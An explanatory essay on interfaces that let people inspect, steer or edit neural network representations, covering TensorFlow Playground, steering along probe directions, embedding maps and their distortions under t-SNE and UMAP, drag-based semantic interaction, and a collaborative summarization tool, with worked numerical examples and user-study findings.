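# Interfaces that let people manipulate a model's learned representations, and whether they build accurate intuitions

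## How people can read and change what a neural network has learned

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, which most users never see. They type a prompt and read a reply, or upload a photograph and get a label. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built interfaces that expose some of these numbers. Some only display them, as a map or a chart. Others add a slider, a brush or an editable field so that a person can change the numbers and see how the output changes. Researchers hope that working with a model in this way will help people, including those with no training in machine learning, understand how it works. Whether it does is an empirical question that is harder to settle than it looks.

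TensorFlow Playground, a free web page that runs a very small network in the browser, is a good place to see what the intermediate numbers are. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2016), in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, presented it as a way for novices to get a feel for neural networks without writing code. The network on the screen has a toy job. Each example is a dot on a square, with a horizontal position x1 and a vertical position x2, and the network has to work out from the position whether the dot is orange or blue. The two numbers pass through layers of small boxes, called units or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. For a unit in the first layer the whole calculation is

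y = ReLU(w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b)

and the result, y, is that unit's activation for that dot. When the user presses play, the network trains: it goes through the dots again and again and adjusts its weights and biases until its output matches their colors, or fails to.

Each box contains a heatmap of the unit's activation at every position on the square. Blue generally marks positive values and orange negative ones. The lines between boxes represent weights, using the same colors for sign and thickness for size. In a network that has learned its task, the heatmaps often grow more complicated from left to right. Units in the first layer split the square with a straight boundary, and later units combine these splits into curved or enclosed regions. Smilkov and colleagues point out that failures are also instructive. In a network with more units than it needs, a viewer can see that a few units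 in the middle have already learned the whole classification, while many others have little effect on the outcome.

A user can also set a network's weights by hand. TensorFlow's live page, *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, shows each weight and bias in a field that the user can edit. For example, a first-layer unit with w1 = 1, w2 = 0.2 and b = 0 computes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for a dot at (0.5, −0.5) and −0.4 for a dot at (−0.5, 0.5), which ReLU turns into 0. If the user changes w2 to 5, the first dot gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second gives 2. This edit turns the unit's boundary from nearly vertical to nearly horizontal, for all inputs at once. Google has learners try the same kind of edit in a similar widget and explains which parts of the network it affects. The other units in that layer stay the same, because their sums don't contain the edited weight,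 but every unit in the later layers depends on the altered one, and so does the output. If the user presses play again, training continues to adjust all the weights, including the edited one.

A layer's activations for one input form the network's representation of that input at that layer. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes treating each neuron as one dimension, which makes the representation a vector, or a point in a space. Most of the later tools rely on this view. Researchers often call the space of all possible representations the latent space, and nearby points in it usually lead to similar outputs. For a layer with two neurons, this space is a plane, which is easy to draw. A large language model has thousands of neurons in a layer and far too many possible inputs to lay out on a square, so no interface can show a complete picture of each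 neuron, as Playground does. Designers of interfaces for such models have to choose what to show.

### Reading and writing along a direction

One popular choice is to show a single direction in the model's latent space. The idea is that some attribute of the input or output, such as formality, varies along this direction, so representations further along it go with more formal text. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews many studies in which researchers found such directions in language models for sentiment, truth, political beliefs and the tendency to refuse a request. Researchers usually find a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell, for example, formal from informal texts using only the activations they produce in the model.

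Suppose a layer has two neurons, an input gives the representation h = (2, 1), and a probe has found that formality runs along v = (0.6, 0.8). This v has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To read the attribute, multiply the matching coordinates and add:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

To write it, add a multiple of v to the representation while the model runs, and let the later layers carry on from there. Researchers call this steering. With a multiple of 3 the new representation is

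(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

and the new reading is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5.0, higher by exactly 3. A slider labeled "formality" can do just this, with the multiple set by the position of the knob.

Moving the slider also changed the first coordinate from 2 to 3.8. If that coordinate also represented the length of the reply, a user who asked for formality would get a change in length too. The size of this side effect is easy to calculate. The reading along any other direction of length 1 shifts by 3 times that direction's product with v, computed as above. For the first coordinate, whose direction is (1, 0), the shift is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The reading stays the same only along directions at right angles to v, such as (−0.8, 0.6), where it is −1.0 before and after. In a real model, the attributes people care about may not lie at right angles to one another, and Huang and colleagues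 list side effects on unrelated behavior among the known weaknesses of steering. They add that a steering direction often works unevenly on material unlike the data it came from, and that some attributes don't seem to follow a straight line.

A reading of 2.0 shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the later layers use it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants, which may encode an applicant's demographic group without this affecting its recommendation. Steering can help test whether the model uses the information. If a push along the direction leaves the output unchanged, that is a sign that the model may not use it. A push that changes the output is harder to interpret. If ordinary inputs give readings between 0 and 3, a reading of 5 never occurs in normal use, and the later layers' response to it may reveal little about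 how they process a normal applicant.

### When does looking become collaboration?

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, sorted interfaces by how tightly the display connects to the model. At the loosest level, passive observation, the user looks at fixed information, such as a heatmap over a photograph that marks the pixels behind a label. Interactive observation lets the user change the input or call up internal representations to test several guesses about the model in one place. Gehrmann and colleagues call these forward interactions because they follow the model's computation from input to output. In interactive collaboration, the user's feedback shapes the model, which they call a backward interaction.

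"Backward" can mean that a user changes the model's parameters, for instance by supplying labels for further training, or that a user changes an output and the system works out which internal choices would have led to it. The second kind usually requires the designers to build in a hook, an internal variable that a user can read and set.

| Level | What the user can do | Example | Kind of interface |
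|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Look at a fixed display | TensorBoard, which charts a model's progress in training | Exploratory |
| Interactive observation | Change the input, call up internal representations | Embedding Projector, a viewer for maps of representations | Exploratory |
| Interactive collaboration | Change parameters or internal choices and get a new result | TensorFlow Playground | Collaborative |

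The examples and their levels come from Gehrmann and colleagues. The last column uses a simpler test to sort the levels into exploratory and collaborative. In an exploratory interface, the user inspects the model or varies its input without changing its internal choices. In a collaborative interface, the user changes the model's parameters or internal choices, and the model produces a new result.

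The Playground is in the bottom row because the user can alter the network itself. Its purpose is exploration, since people use it to learn and nobody needs help sorting orange dots from blue ones. Seq2Seq-Vis, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, helps users find the source of errors in machine translation. Its users can do more than watch, because they can constrain the translation while the model produces it. Gehrmann and colleagues still classify it as interactive observation, on the grounds that its interactions run only forward and serve understanding. What the user's action changes is therefore a better basis for classifying these tools than their purpose, though it leaves "collaborative" meaning fairly little. For Gehrmann and colleagues, the word also requires a user and a model to work on the same output, with neither dominating. In their view, a face recognizer that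 unlocks a phone couldn't qualify, because it yields no shared product.

They also distinguish shaping a model from shaping one of its decisions. When they sorted the existing tools in 2019, they listed only one interface that let a person shape a single decision, the image editor GANPaint. They attributed this gap partly to timing, because deep learning had only recently become good enough for such interfaces. They also argued that this kind of control requires designing the model and the interface together. Steering has weakened the case for joint design, since it works on the activations of a model that nobody built with an interface in mind. But unlike a purpose-built hook, steering offers no assurance from the model's structure that a variable controls what it is labeled as controlling.

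An interface's users matter as much as its features. Gehrmann and colleagues divide users into three roles, taken from earlier work by Strobelt and others. Architects develop new kinds of models. Trainers apply known kinds to a task in which they are experts. End-users work with a finished model and may not know how it functions, though they may know their own field very well. A pathologist searching an archive of tissue images and a teenager using a chatbot are both end-users and non-specialists, people without training in machine learning, but the pathologist can check a result against years of experience and the teenager often can't. Calling an audience "non-experts" therefore requires some care. Hohman and colleagues count the Playground among the tools for non-experts, whereas Smilkov and colleagues chose its controls based on their experience teaching software engineers.

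### Inspect, steer and edit

Seven years after Gehrmann's group, Huang and colleagues divided the user's actions more finely, writing mainly about language models. Inspecting means reading internal representations without altering them. Steering means changing the model's behavior by changing its representations, generally by degrees, as with the multiple of v above. Editing means making a targeted change to a representation or a parameter, such as replacing one value or switching a component off. In the Playground, hovering over a unit to enlarge its heatmap is inspecting, and typing 5 into a weight field is editing. An interface that only lets users inspect is exploratory, while one that lets them steer or edit is collaborative.

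The action is one of four dimensions in Huang and colleagues' scheme. The others are the part of the model that the user reaches (activations, larger components, circuits or parameters), what that part represents (a concept, a computation, information about the user, a behavior) and the purpose. Purposes include understanding the mechanism, auditing a model for bias and controlling what it does. Huang and colleagues rule out some combinations, such as steering parameters, because they use "steering" only for changes to representations. Directions to steer often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which people or other models then label.

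Huang and colleagues placed eleven existing interfaces in this scheme and judged that only three, all for chatbots, served lay users. TalkTuner shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it. The other two, both versions of a tool named Neural Transparency, show which personality traits a chatbot is likely to display but don't let users change anything. Most of the remaining eight are for researchers and safety auditors, who want to see the features and circuits directly.

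The count is rough because Huang and colleagues offer the eleven as examples, not as a complete list. They leave GANPaint out of the lay group, although anyone who can use a digital brush can use it, and they don't include the Playground at all. Still, the imbalance fits their account of what each audience wants. They read earlier studies as showing that lay users mostly want to know how far to trust an answer and how to control the conversation, and care less about mechanisms. That is a reason to doubt that an auditor's tool with a friendlier interface would help them much.

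### Two places where an intuition can fail

A person who uses one of these tools forms a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two links that must hold for that mental model to be right: the explanation must accurately reflect the model's reasoning, and that accuracy must carry over into the user's understanding.

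The display can misrepresent the model. A probe may find a direction for "age" that the model never uses, or a feature's label may describe only part of what activates it. Huang and colleagues mention a newer risk that a second language model, used to describe activations in ordinary sentences, may invent a fluent description with no basis in the first model's computation. Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely a display matches what the model computes and uses.

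A user can also misread an accurate display. In Google's weight exercise, for example, a learner might change a weight, see that none of the numbers on the screen has changed, and wrongly conclude that the weight affects nothing. ReLU turns both 0 and −5 into 0, so a unit's calculation can change while its displayed value stays the same.

Most research has focused on the display rather than its users. Baer and colleagues tested the effect on users by varying how faithful the display was. They invented a classifier that labeled line charts as Class A or Class B according to a known stretch of the line. They then gave 200 participants heatmaps that overlapped with that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, with each participant seeing only one level. In 20 training rounds, participants guessed the label and then learned the classifier's answer. In 20 test rounds, they guessed without being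 told the answer. The charts were artificial, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject.

Participants predicted the classifier's answers less accurately when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent faithful than when they were 100 percent faithful. Accuracy did not drop further between 70 and 55 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore mattered, but its effect was not the smooth one that developers assume when they work to raise a faithfulness score by a few points. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted the classifier's answers well above chance. The simulated classifier and highlighted charts used here differ from a language model with sliders, but the result shows that a faithful display may leave many viewers without an understanding of the model.

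### What counts as evidence that someone has understood

Studies of these interfaces use very different measures of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that studies with non-experts typically measure how well people do a task, whether they trust the model when they should, or what they report about their own understanding and trust. It also cites a survey that found that such studies often have inconsistent results, mainly because their methods differ so much. The measures can be ranked by how much they can prove.

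Enjoyment, satisfaction and trust are the weakest evidence that people have learned something accurate. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each attempt, a third got useful explanations, a third got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. People rated the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. In the test that followed, those who had received useful explanations earned larger bonuses than either other group. They also made smaller errors than those who had received empty explanations, but their advantage in error over the group without explanations was not statistically significant. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with their trust in it but only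 modestly with their accuracy at the task. Smilkov and colleagues' evidence about the Playground is also of this weaker kind. They describe onlookers who laughed and gasped as a network failed on the spiral pattern, and a Reddit thread where people competed to solve it, but they ran no controlled test of what anyone learned.

Self-rated understanding is a more relevant measure, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chromik and others in which users who saw explanations of a few individual decisions believed they understood a system, then lowered their ratings after taking a test on it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings tracked the ability to predict the classifier only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on questionnaires, because users can't normally tell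 whether the display is correct. Calibration is the agreement between how well people think they understand a model and how well they actually understand it, so a study has to measure both to assess it.

Knowledge tests measure whether people can answer factual questions about a model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with five options about how its model worked and what the accompanying charts showed. Participants also had to find the ranges where the model did badly, which the researchers had created by withholding training data there. General knowledge of the subject helps little with that question because the weak spots are specific to the model. A limitation of knowledge tests is that a person can learn to read a chart without being able to predict what the model will do.

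Correctly predicting the model's behavior on new cases is the strongest of these measures, provided that people can't get the right answer without understanding the model. Someone who knows about house prices, for example, can guess what a competent house-price model will output without having learned anything about the model. Baer and colleagues used artificial charts to prevent this kind of guessing, and cases where the model is wrong are useful for the same reason. For a tool that lets people steer or edit a model, the matching test is to ask them what a change will do before they make it, as in Google's exercise, where learners commit to an answer before they touch the weight. Even good predictions leave some doubt about whether people understand the model, because some participants who correctly predicted the artificial classifier's behavior described the wrong pattern when Baer and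 colleagues asked them what it was using. A wrong rule that happens to fit the test cases can fail on the next ones.

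## Embedding maps: exploring by projection and by dragging points

A representation with hundreds of dimensions can be flattened into a map to make it viewable. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a web tool that does this for embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to items such as words, songs or images. In one hypothetical example, an engineer checks that a song recommender places "Whole Lotta Love", but not "Let It Go" from *Frozen*, close to "Stairway to Heaven".

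The Projector shows each item as a dot, which the user can find by searching for its label. Clicking a dot lists its nearest neighbors with their distances and highlights those neighbors on the map. The user can also isolate a group of dots and make a new map from them alone. None of this changes the embedding, so the Projector is an exploratory interface.

Users can also define their own axis by entering two search terms. The tool averages the vectors of the items that match each term, and the difference between the two averages becomes the axis. If phrases ending in an exclamation point average (3, 1) and phrases ending in a period average (1, 1), the axis is (2, 0), a direction like the one a probe finds. Smilkov and colleagues tried this on common email phrases and found a surprisingly regular relationship between the two endings. But the tool will produce an axis for almost any pair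 of searches, so an axis alone proves little. The evidence is stronger if items that matched neither search also fall in a sensible order along the axis.

Smilkov and colleagues based the design on informal interviews with engineers and researchers at Google, and they report no test of what users learned from it. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents a newer tool of the same kind. In one example, a user filters a map of 196,630 wine reviews by country and rating, then reads an outlying review. The paper evaluates the tool's features and drawing speed, but not what people learn from using it.

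### How hundreds of dimensions become two

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. A point's readings along these two directions, calculated as in the formality example, give its position on the map. The map ignores everything else about the point. Suppose the two directions are the first two of three coordinates. Points at (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 3) then land on the same spot, although they are 3 apart. This kind of projection never increases the distance between two points, so points that are far apart on the map are at least as far apart in the original space, but points that overlap on the map may not be close together. The Projector computes ten such directions and lets the user choose which two or three to display, so points that overlap in one view may separate in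 another.

PCA also gives the same map every time. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which describes a tool for comparing embeddings, gives this as one reason for making PCA the default.

The Projector's other main method, t-SNE, gives up on preserving distances in order to keep neighbors together. For each point, it turns the distances d to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

share = exp(−d² / 2σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all other points)

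σ sets how fast the shares fall with distance. The algorithm chooses a separate σ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. If a point has only two others around it, at distances 1 and 2, then with σ = 1 the expression gives 0.607 and 0.135, so the shares are 82 and 18 percent.

The algorithm then places dots on the plane and calculates comparable shares from the distances between them, using a formula that falls off more slowly with distance. It keeps moving the dots to make the two sets of shares more similar, until small moves no longer help.

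UMAP, a method from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbors and looks for a layout that reproduces those links. According to *Reviewer #2* (2025), UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in how it lays out the points, and much less in how it models their relationships. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, explains that analysts typically run t-SNE or UMAP on the output of PCA, and it warns that repeating the calculation can give a different picture.

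### Why sizes, distances and gaps can mislead

If the two distances in the example grow to 10 and 20, the algorithm raises σ to 10 and the shares are again 82 and 18 percent. A loose group of points therefore gets the same shares as a tight one, and the map shows them at similar sizes. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrated this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* with two clusters that looked about equally large on the t-SNE maps, although one was ten times as spread out as the other.

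Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. When they repeated the test with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly. Someone mapping a real embedding usually doesn't know the true distances, so they can't tell which setting to believe.

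Even the clusters in a t-SNE map may not be real. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map appeared to contain dramatic clusters. At 30, the points were spread almost evenly, which is close to the truth for such a cloud and, in their view, more accurate than any linear projection could be. So t-SNE can reveal structure that PCA misses, but users have to know which settings to distrust.

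Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any t-SNE map with cleanly separated clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters barely differ, so poor settings are not the only problem. Their proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged. In the example above, adding 100 to the squared distances of 1 and 4 gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbor was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5 percent farther, yet the shares are still 82 and 18 percent.

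Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original's, and the two UMAP maps were also similar. Ranking each cell's neighbors by distance gave the same order in both datasets, so the maps misrepresented how strong the clusters were, but not which cells were closest.

A few added points can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. It separated the groups until they added one point at the average of all the data. In so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbor of most of the others, and t-SNE pulled them toward it. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters. The researchers then ran t-SNE on the language model RoBERTa's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 such points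 halved a standard score of how well the map separated the five news topics. They placed the points to do damage, so the experiment shows how badly a map can fail but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

### What people get right and wrong

Unlike on the geographic maps most people learned to read, distance on an embedding map doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a UMAP map of data analyses, ranks what a reader can safely conclude. Nearby points are similar, and groups of them tend to belong together. Two distant points are unrelated, but a reader can't conclude that they are twice as unrelated as a pair half as far apart. A point's absolute position means nothing because the axes are arbitrary.

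Specialists often go beyond these limits. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many used them for tasks that the methods don't support, such as comparing distances between clusters, and more than 40 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar among papers published after two well-known warnings from 2016 and 2019. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that preserves distances as well as it can, were also unsuitable. These judgments are rough because hardly any of the papers reported settings such as perplexity, so Jeon and colleagues judged by the method alone.

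*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people outside visualization research also tend to read meaning into the distances between clusters.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who used these maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Jeon and colleagues cite work by Doh and others showing that people prefer maps with clearly separated groups. Because t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate that separation, the map that looks most convincing may be one of the least accurate.

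In a user study by Xia and others, described by Jeon and colleagues, participants identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. The finding on outliers seems to conflict with a test by Bergam and colleagues on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. By their measure the fraudulent records were outliers, yet t-SNE mixed them in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. The two results can both be right, since t-SNE may make outliers easy to find in some datasets and hide them in others. Users therefore can't conclude that a dataset has no outliers because they see none on a t-SNE map.

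Xia's participants answered questions about the structure of data. Knowing that two words are neighbors doesn't show whether the network uses that similarity, and a probe's reading has the same limitation.

### Dragging points to change the distances

The maps described so far let the user change the view but not tell the system that points are in the wrong place. Endert, Han and colleagues (2011), in *Observation-level Interaction with Statistical Models for Visual Analytics*, proposed letting people move the points, and distinguished two kinds of drag. In an exploratory drag, the system rearranges the other points using the existing measure of similarity, and the user sees which ones follow the moved point. In an expressive drag, the user indicates that two items should be closer, and the system works out which features would make them so. This approach became known as semantic interaction.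 It reverses the process in *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration* (2018), where the user edits an item's features and watches it move.

Virginia Tech's *Andromeda* lets people drag points on a map made with weighted multidimensional scaling (MDS). Each feature has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system starts with equal weights and lays out the points so that their distances on the map match the weighted distances between their features as closely as possible. When a user drags points, it holds them in place and solves for the weights that best fit their new positions.

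Suppose three items have two features each, with A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 3). The squared distance between two items is

d² = w1 × Δ1² + w2 × Δ2²

where Δ1 and Δ2 are the differences in the two features. With both weights at 0.5, B is √(0.5 × 9) = 2.12 from A, and so is C. The user now drags B to a distance of 0.95 from A. To match this, the system needs w1 × 9 = 0.95², or about 0.9, so w1 becomes 0.1 and w2 becomes 0.9. C is now √(0.9 × 9) = 2.85 from A. The user didn't touch C, but it moved away because the second feature gained the weight that the first one lost.

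The drag was also ambiguous. B started 3 away from C, and on the screen the drag brought it to within 2.32 of C's old position. No weights that add up to 1 can reproduce that distance, because B and C differ by 3 on both features and so stay exactly 3 apart. The system has to decide whether the user meant B's distance from A, its distance from C, or both. *Toward Addressing Ambiguous Interactions and Inferring User Intent* (Wenskovitch, Dowling and North, 2024) calls this the "with respect to what" problem and traces it to earlier work on Andromeda by Self and others. *Observation-Level Interaction with Clustering and Dimension Reduction Algorithms* (Wenskovitch and North, 2017) suggests displaying explicit clusters to give users a clear target when they move a point.

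More features make it even harder to guess why the user moved the points. Moving one pair gives only one equation, but with 500 features, 499 weights are free to vary, so many different sets of weights would fit the same drag.

In Endert and colleagues' example with 1990 US census data, the user dragged a few people with incomes below $15,000 into one group and a few with incomes above $60,000 into another. The system then gave 29 percent of the weight to income, 25 percent to whether people had worked the full year, 20 percent to how they traveled to work and 10 percent to education. These weights could be a useful hint about which attributes go along with income. The new map clearly separated the income groups, but this is weak evidence of a natural division in the population, because the system had chosen the weights to produce the separation the user asked for.

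Dragging of this kind changes how the map measures distance but doesn't change the items. In the small example, B is still (3, 0). If a neural network had produced these vectors, it would keep producing the same ones and its outputs would not change, so the user would only be exploring the network. The drag would affect what a system does only if the mapping tool passed the new weights to it. For example, a search engine that received them would rank B ahead of C as a match for A, where before they had tied.

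*DeepVA* (2020) applies the method to image features from a neural network, with a slider for each feature's weight. These features have no names, so the user has to work out what they represent from how the pictures move. Increasing the weight of feature 244 lined up photographs of deer by antler size, which suggested that the feature represents antlers. But it might instead represent something that goes along with antlers, such as being an adult male.

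There is little evidence from users. In *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics* (2012), Endert, Fiaux and North described ForceSPIRE, a text analysis tool. Dropping a document onto a pinned one raises the weights of the terms they share, but dragging alone doesn't change the weights of a document's terms. In the researchers' demonstration, one computer science student took 70 minutes to uncover a fictional terrorist plot hidden in 50 documents. They wrote that a formal user study was still necessary, and reported one in *Semantic Interaction for Sensemaking* (2012), which found that the term weights captured users' reasoning.

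That finding is about how well the system captured what its users were thinking, not whether they knew what it had changed. The design could both help and hinder that understanding, because its stated principles include showing people the parameters the system has learned but also shielding them from the complexity of the underlying model.

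## A summarization tool that lets the writer change the model's choices

Gehrmann and colleagues proposed collaborative semantic inference (CSI), a way of designing a neural network and its interface together so that a person can see and change a choice the model makes while producing its output. Dragging a point in Andromeda, by contrast, changes only the map. The CSI demonstration is a tool that helps a writer summarize an article.

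An ordinary summarizer takes an article and returns a summary. A writer who doesn't like the summary can edit it, but the model doesn't help her check her edits, and if the summary is bad enough she has to write her own. Gehrmann (2020), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, imagines this writer as a journalist named Anna, who has a duty to report accurately and her own idea of what matters in the article. He argues that Anna needs a way to overrule the model's choices as well as an explanation of them.

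Few tools offered that in 2019. Gehrmann and colleagues' classification of 33 existing tools and methods also separates those that deal with the model as a whole from those that deal with a single decision. Counting its entries gives:

| Level | The model as a whole | A single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | 6 | 7 |
| Interactive observation | 9 | 6 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4 | 1 |

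GANPaint is the only entry in the bottom right. The table covers only some of the related work, so its counts are a rough guide to the field. It also leaves out older translation software that let a translator and a machine work on the same sentence. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, those techniques didn't carry over to deep learning, so part of the gap was an ability that newer models had lost. They mention Google Translate as a partial exception. When a Turkish sentence doesn't specify a person's gender, the program offers masculine and feminine translations and the user picks one.

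### The hook as a variable

Gehrmann and colleagues compare a hook to the lever that sends a train down the left or right track. A model without a lever may correctly predict where the train will end up, but nobody can see which track it took. If the model has to set a lever first, a user can see the lever's position and change it.

Mathematically, the lever is a discrete latent variable, written z. It is discrete because it takes one of a few separate values, such as 0 or 1, and latent because it appears in neither the input nor the output, so the model has to infer it. A summarizer writes one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. With a hook, that probability is

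p(next word) = Σ over z of p(next word | z) × p(z)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the model adds up the results for all values of z. Every term also depends on the article and the words already written, which the formula omits for brevity. A hook network computes p(z), and a prediction network computes p(next word | z).

Suppose z = 1 means that a sentence about polar ice is important enough to use, and z = 0 means that it isn't. The hook network gives z = 1 a probability of 0.7. The prediction network gives the word "ice" a probability of 0.6 if z = 1 and 0.1 if z = 0. Then

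p("ice") = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

This is forward inference, from the article to the summary. Backward inference starts with the finished text and works out which value of z probably lay behind it. If the summary contains "ice", then

p(z = 1 | "ice") = 0.42 ÷ 0.45 = 0.93

Seeing the word "ice" has raised the probability of z = 1 from 0.7 to 0.93, so an interface could highlight the sentence about polar ice as a likely source. If the user doesn't want that sentence, she can force z to 0, which leaves only one term in the sum and lowers the probability of "ice" to 0.1. Forcing z to 1 would raise it to 0.6. The networks' weights stay the same, so nothing needs retraining during use.

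A probe can find information that the model never uses. A hook is less exposed to this problem because the prediction network takes z as an input, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that z has any effect. If the trained prediction network gave "ice" a probability of 0.45 for both values of z, the user couldn't change that probability by changing z.

### What deselecting a sentence does

The summarization tool's model has an encoder, which turns each word of the article into a vector, and a decoder, which writes the summary. At each step, an attention mechanism assigns a weight to each word in the article, roughly indicating how much the decoder is drawing on that word. The model then either copies a word from the article or generates one from its own vocabulary.

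Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, found that models of this kind copy passages that are too long. In their baseline, more than half of the copied words belonged to runs of over ten words, compared with 10 percent in summaries by people. They pointed to evidence that people first pick out the important phrases and then paraphrase them. To imitate this, they trained a second network, the content selector, to estimate how likely each word of the article was to belong in the summary, and they blocked the model from copying words that scored below a threshold. This raised the model's score on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries from 36.4 to 38.3. The selector still made many mistakes. It found over 60 percent of the words that belonged in the summary, and a little more than half of its picks were correct.

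CSI lets the writer control this selector. Each word in the article has a hook, set to 1 if the model may copy the word and 0 if it may not. When the writer deselects a sentence, the system sets the hook for every word in it to 0.

That stops the model from copying those words, but not from generating them. Suppose that at some step the model copies with probability 0.8 and would then choose "ice" with probability 0.5, and that it generates with probability 0.2 and would then choose "ice" with probability 0.05. The total is

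0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

If the writer deselects every sentence that contains "ice", the first part disappears, but the second leaves a probability of 0.01. A deselected sentence can also indirectly affect the summary, because the encoder in the 2018 model, on which the tool builds, reads the whole article whatever the selector blocks, so the sentence can still affect the vectors of the words around it. A writer could easily come to believe that the model ignores whatever she deselects. That belief would be wrong, though it would usually fit what she sees. The mistake could matter if a deselected sentence contained an accusation that she wanted to keep out of the summary.

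### How the display traces a summary back to the article

The calculation of 0.93 above involved one hook with two values. A 400-word article has 400 hooks and therefore 2^400 combinations of 0s and 1s, too many to add up. For backward inference, Gehrmann and colleagues instead trained a separate network. It compares the vectors of the article's words with those of the summary's words and estimates how likely it is that the summary used each word in the article. This network works independently of the one that writes the summary, so it can analyze any summary, including sentences the user typed.

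This flexibility makes the display harder to interpret. When the user wrote the sentence, there is no model decision to explain, and the highlights show only which parts of the article seem related. When the model wrote it, the highlights are one network's estimate of what the writing model used. Gehrmann and colleagues don't report how often that estimate is right. They do report that their first backward network was accurate but revealed little of use in the interface, and that they then trained a much better one, which matched human intuition. That probably made the display more helpful to writers, but a display can match people's intuitions and still misrepresent the model. This risk is greatest when the model has done something no reader would expect, which is also when an explanation would be most valuable.

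### One session with the tool

Gehrmann and colleagues describe a session in which Anna summarizes a news article about water on Mars. The article is on the left of the screen and the summary is on the right. Blue highlights mark the parts of the article the model may copy from, and red underlines mark the parts the summary seems to have used. A column of small boxes, one per sentence, is beside each text, so Anna can see the state of every sentence even when the article doesn't fit on the screen.

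Anna reads the article, selects all of it and asks for three sentences. The system runs forward inference to write them, then backward inference to place the red underlines. Gray ribbons between the two columns of boxes show the model's attention, added up by sentence. Hovering over a sentence turns its connections yellow, and Anna uses this to discover that the model has split one long passage of the article into two summary sentences, one about primitive water reservoirs and one about early oceans.

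Anna thinks the model has chosen the right passages but wants more detail. She clicks a button that makes the blue selection match the red underlines, which limits copying to what the summary already covers, and asks for another sentence. The new sentence is about Mars losing its water over billions of years, and she deletes it. The display shows which sentence of the article most influenced the deleted one. She deselects that sentence in the article, asks again, and gets a sentence about water in the polar ice caps, which she keeps.

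The blue selection is the tool's collaborative side, which lets Anna change the model's choices. The red underlines and the ribbons are exploratory and only let her inspect, but without them she would have to guess which of the article's sentences to deselect.

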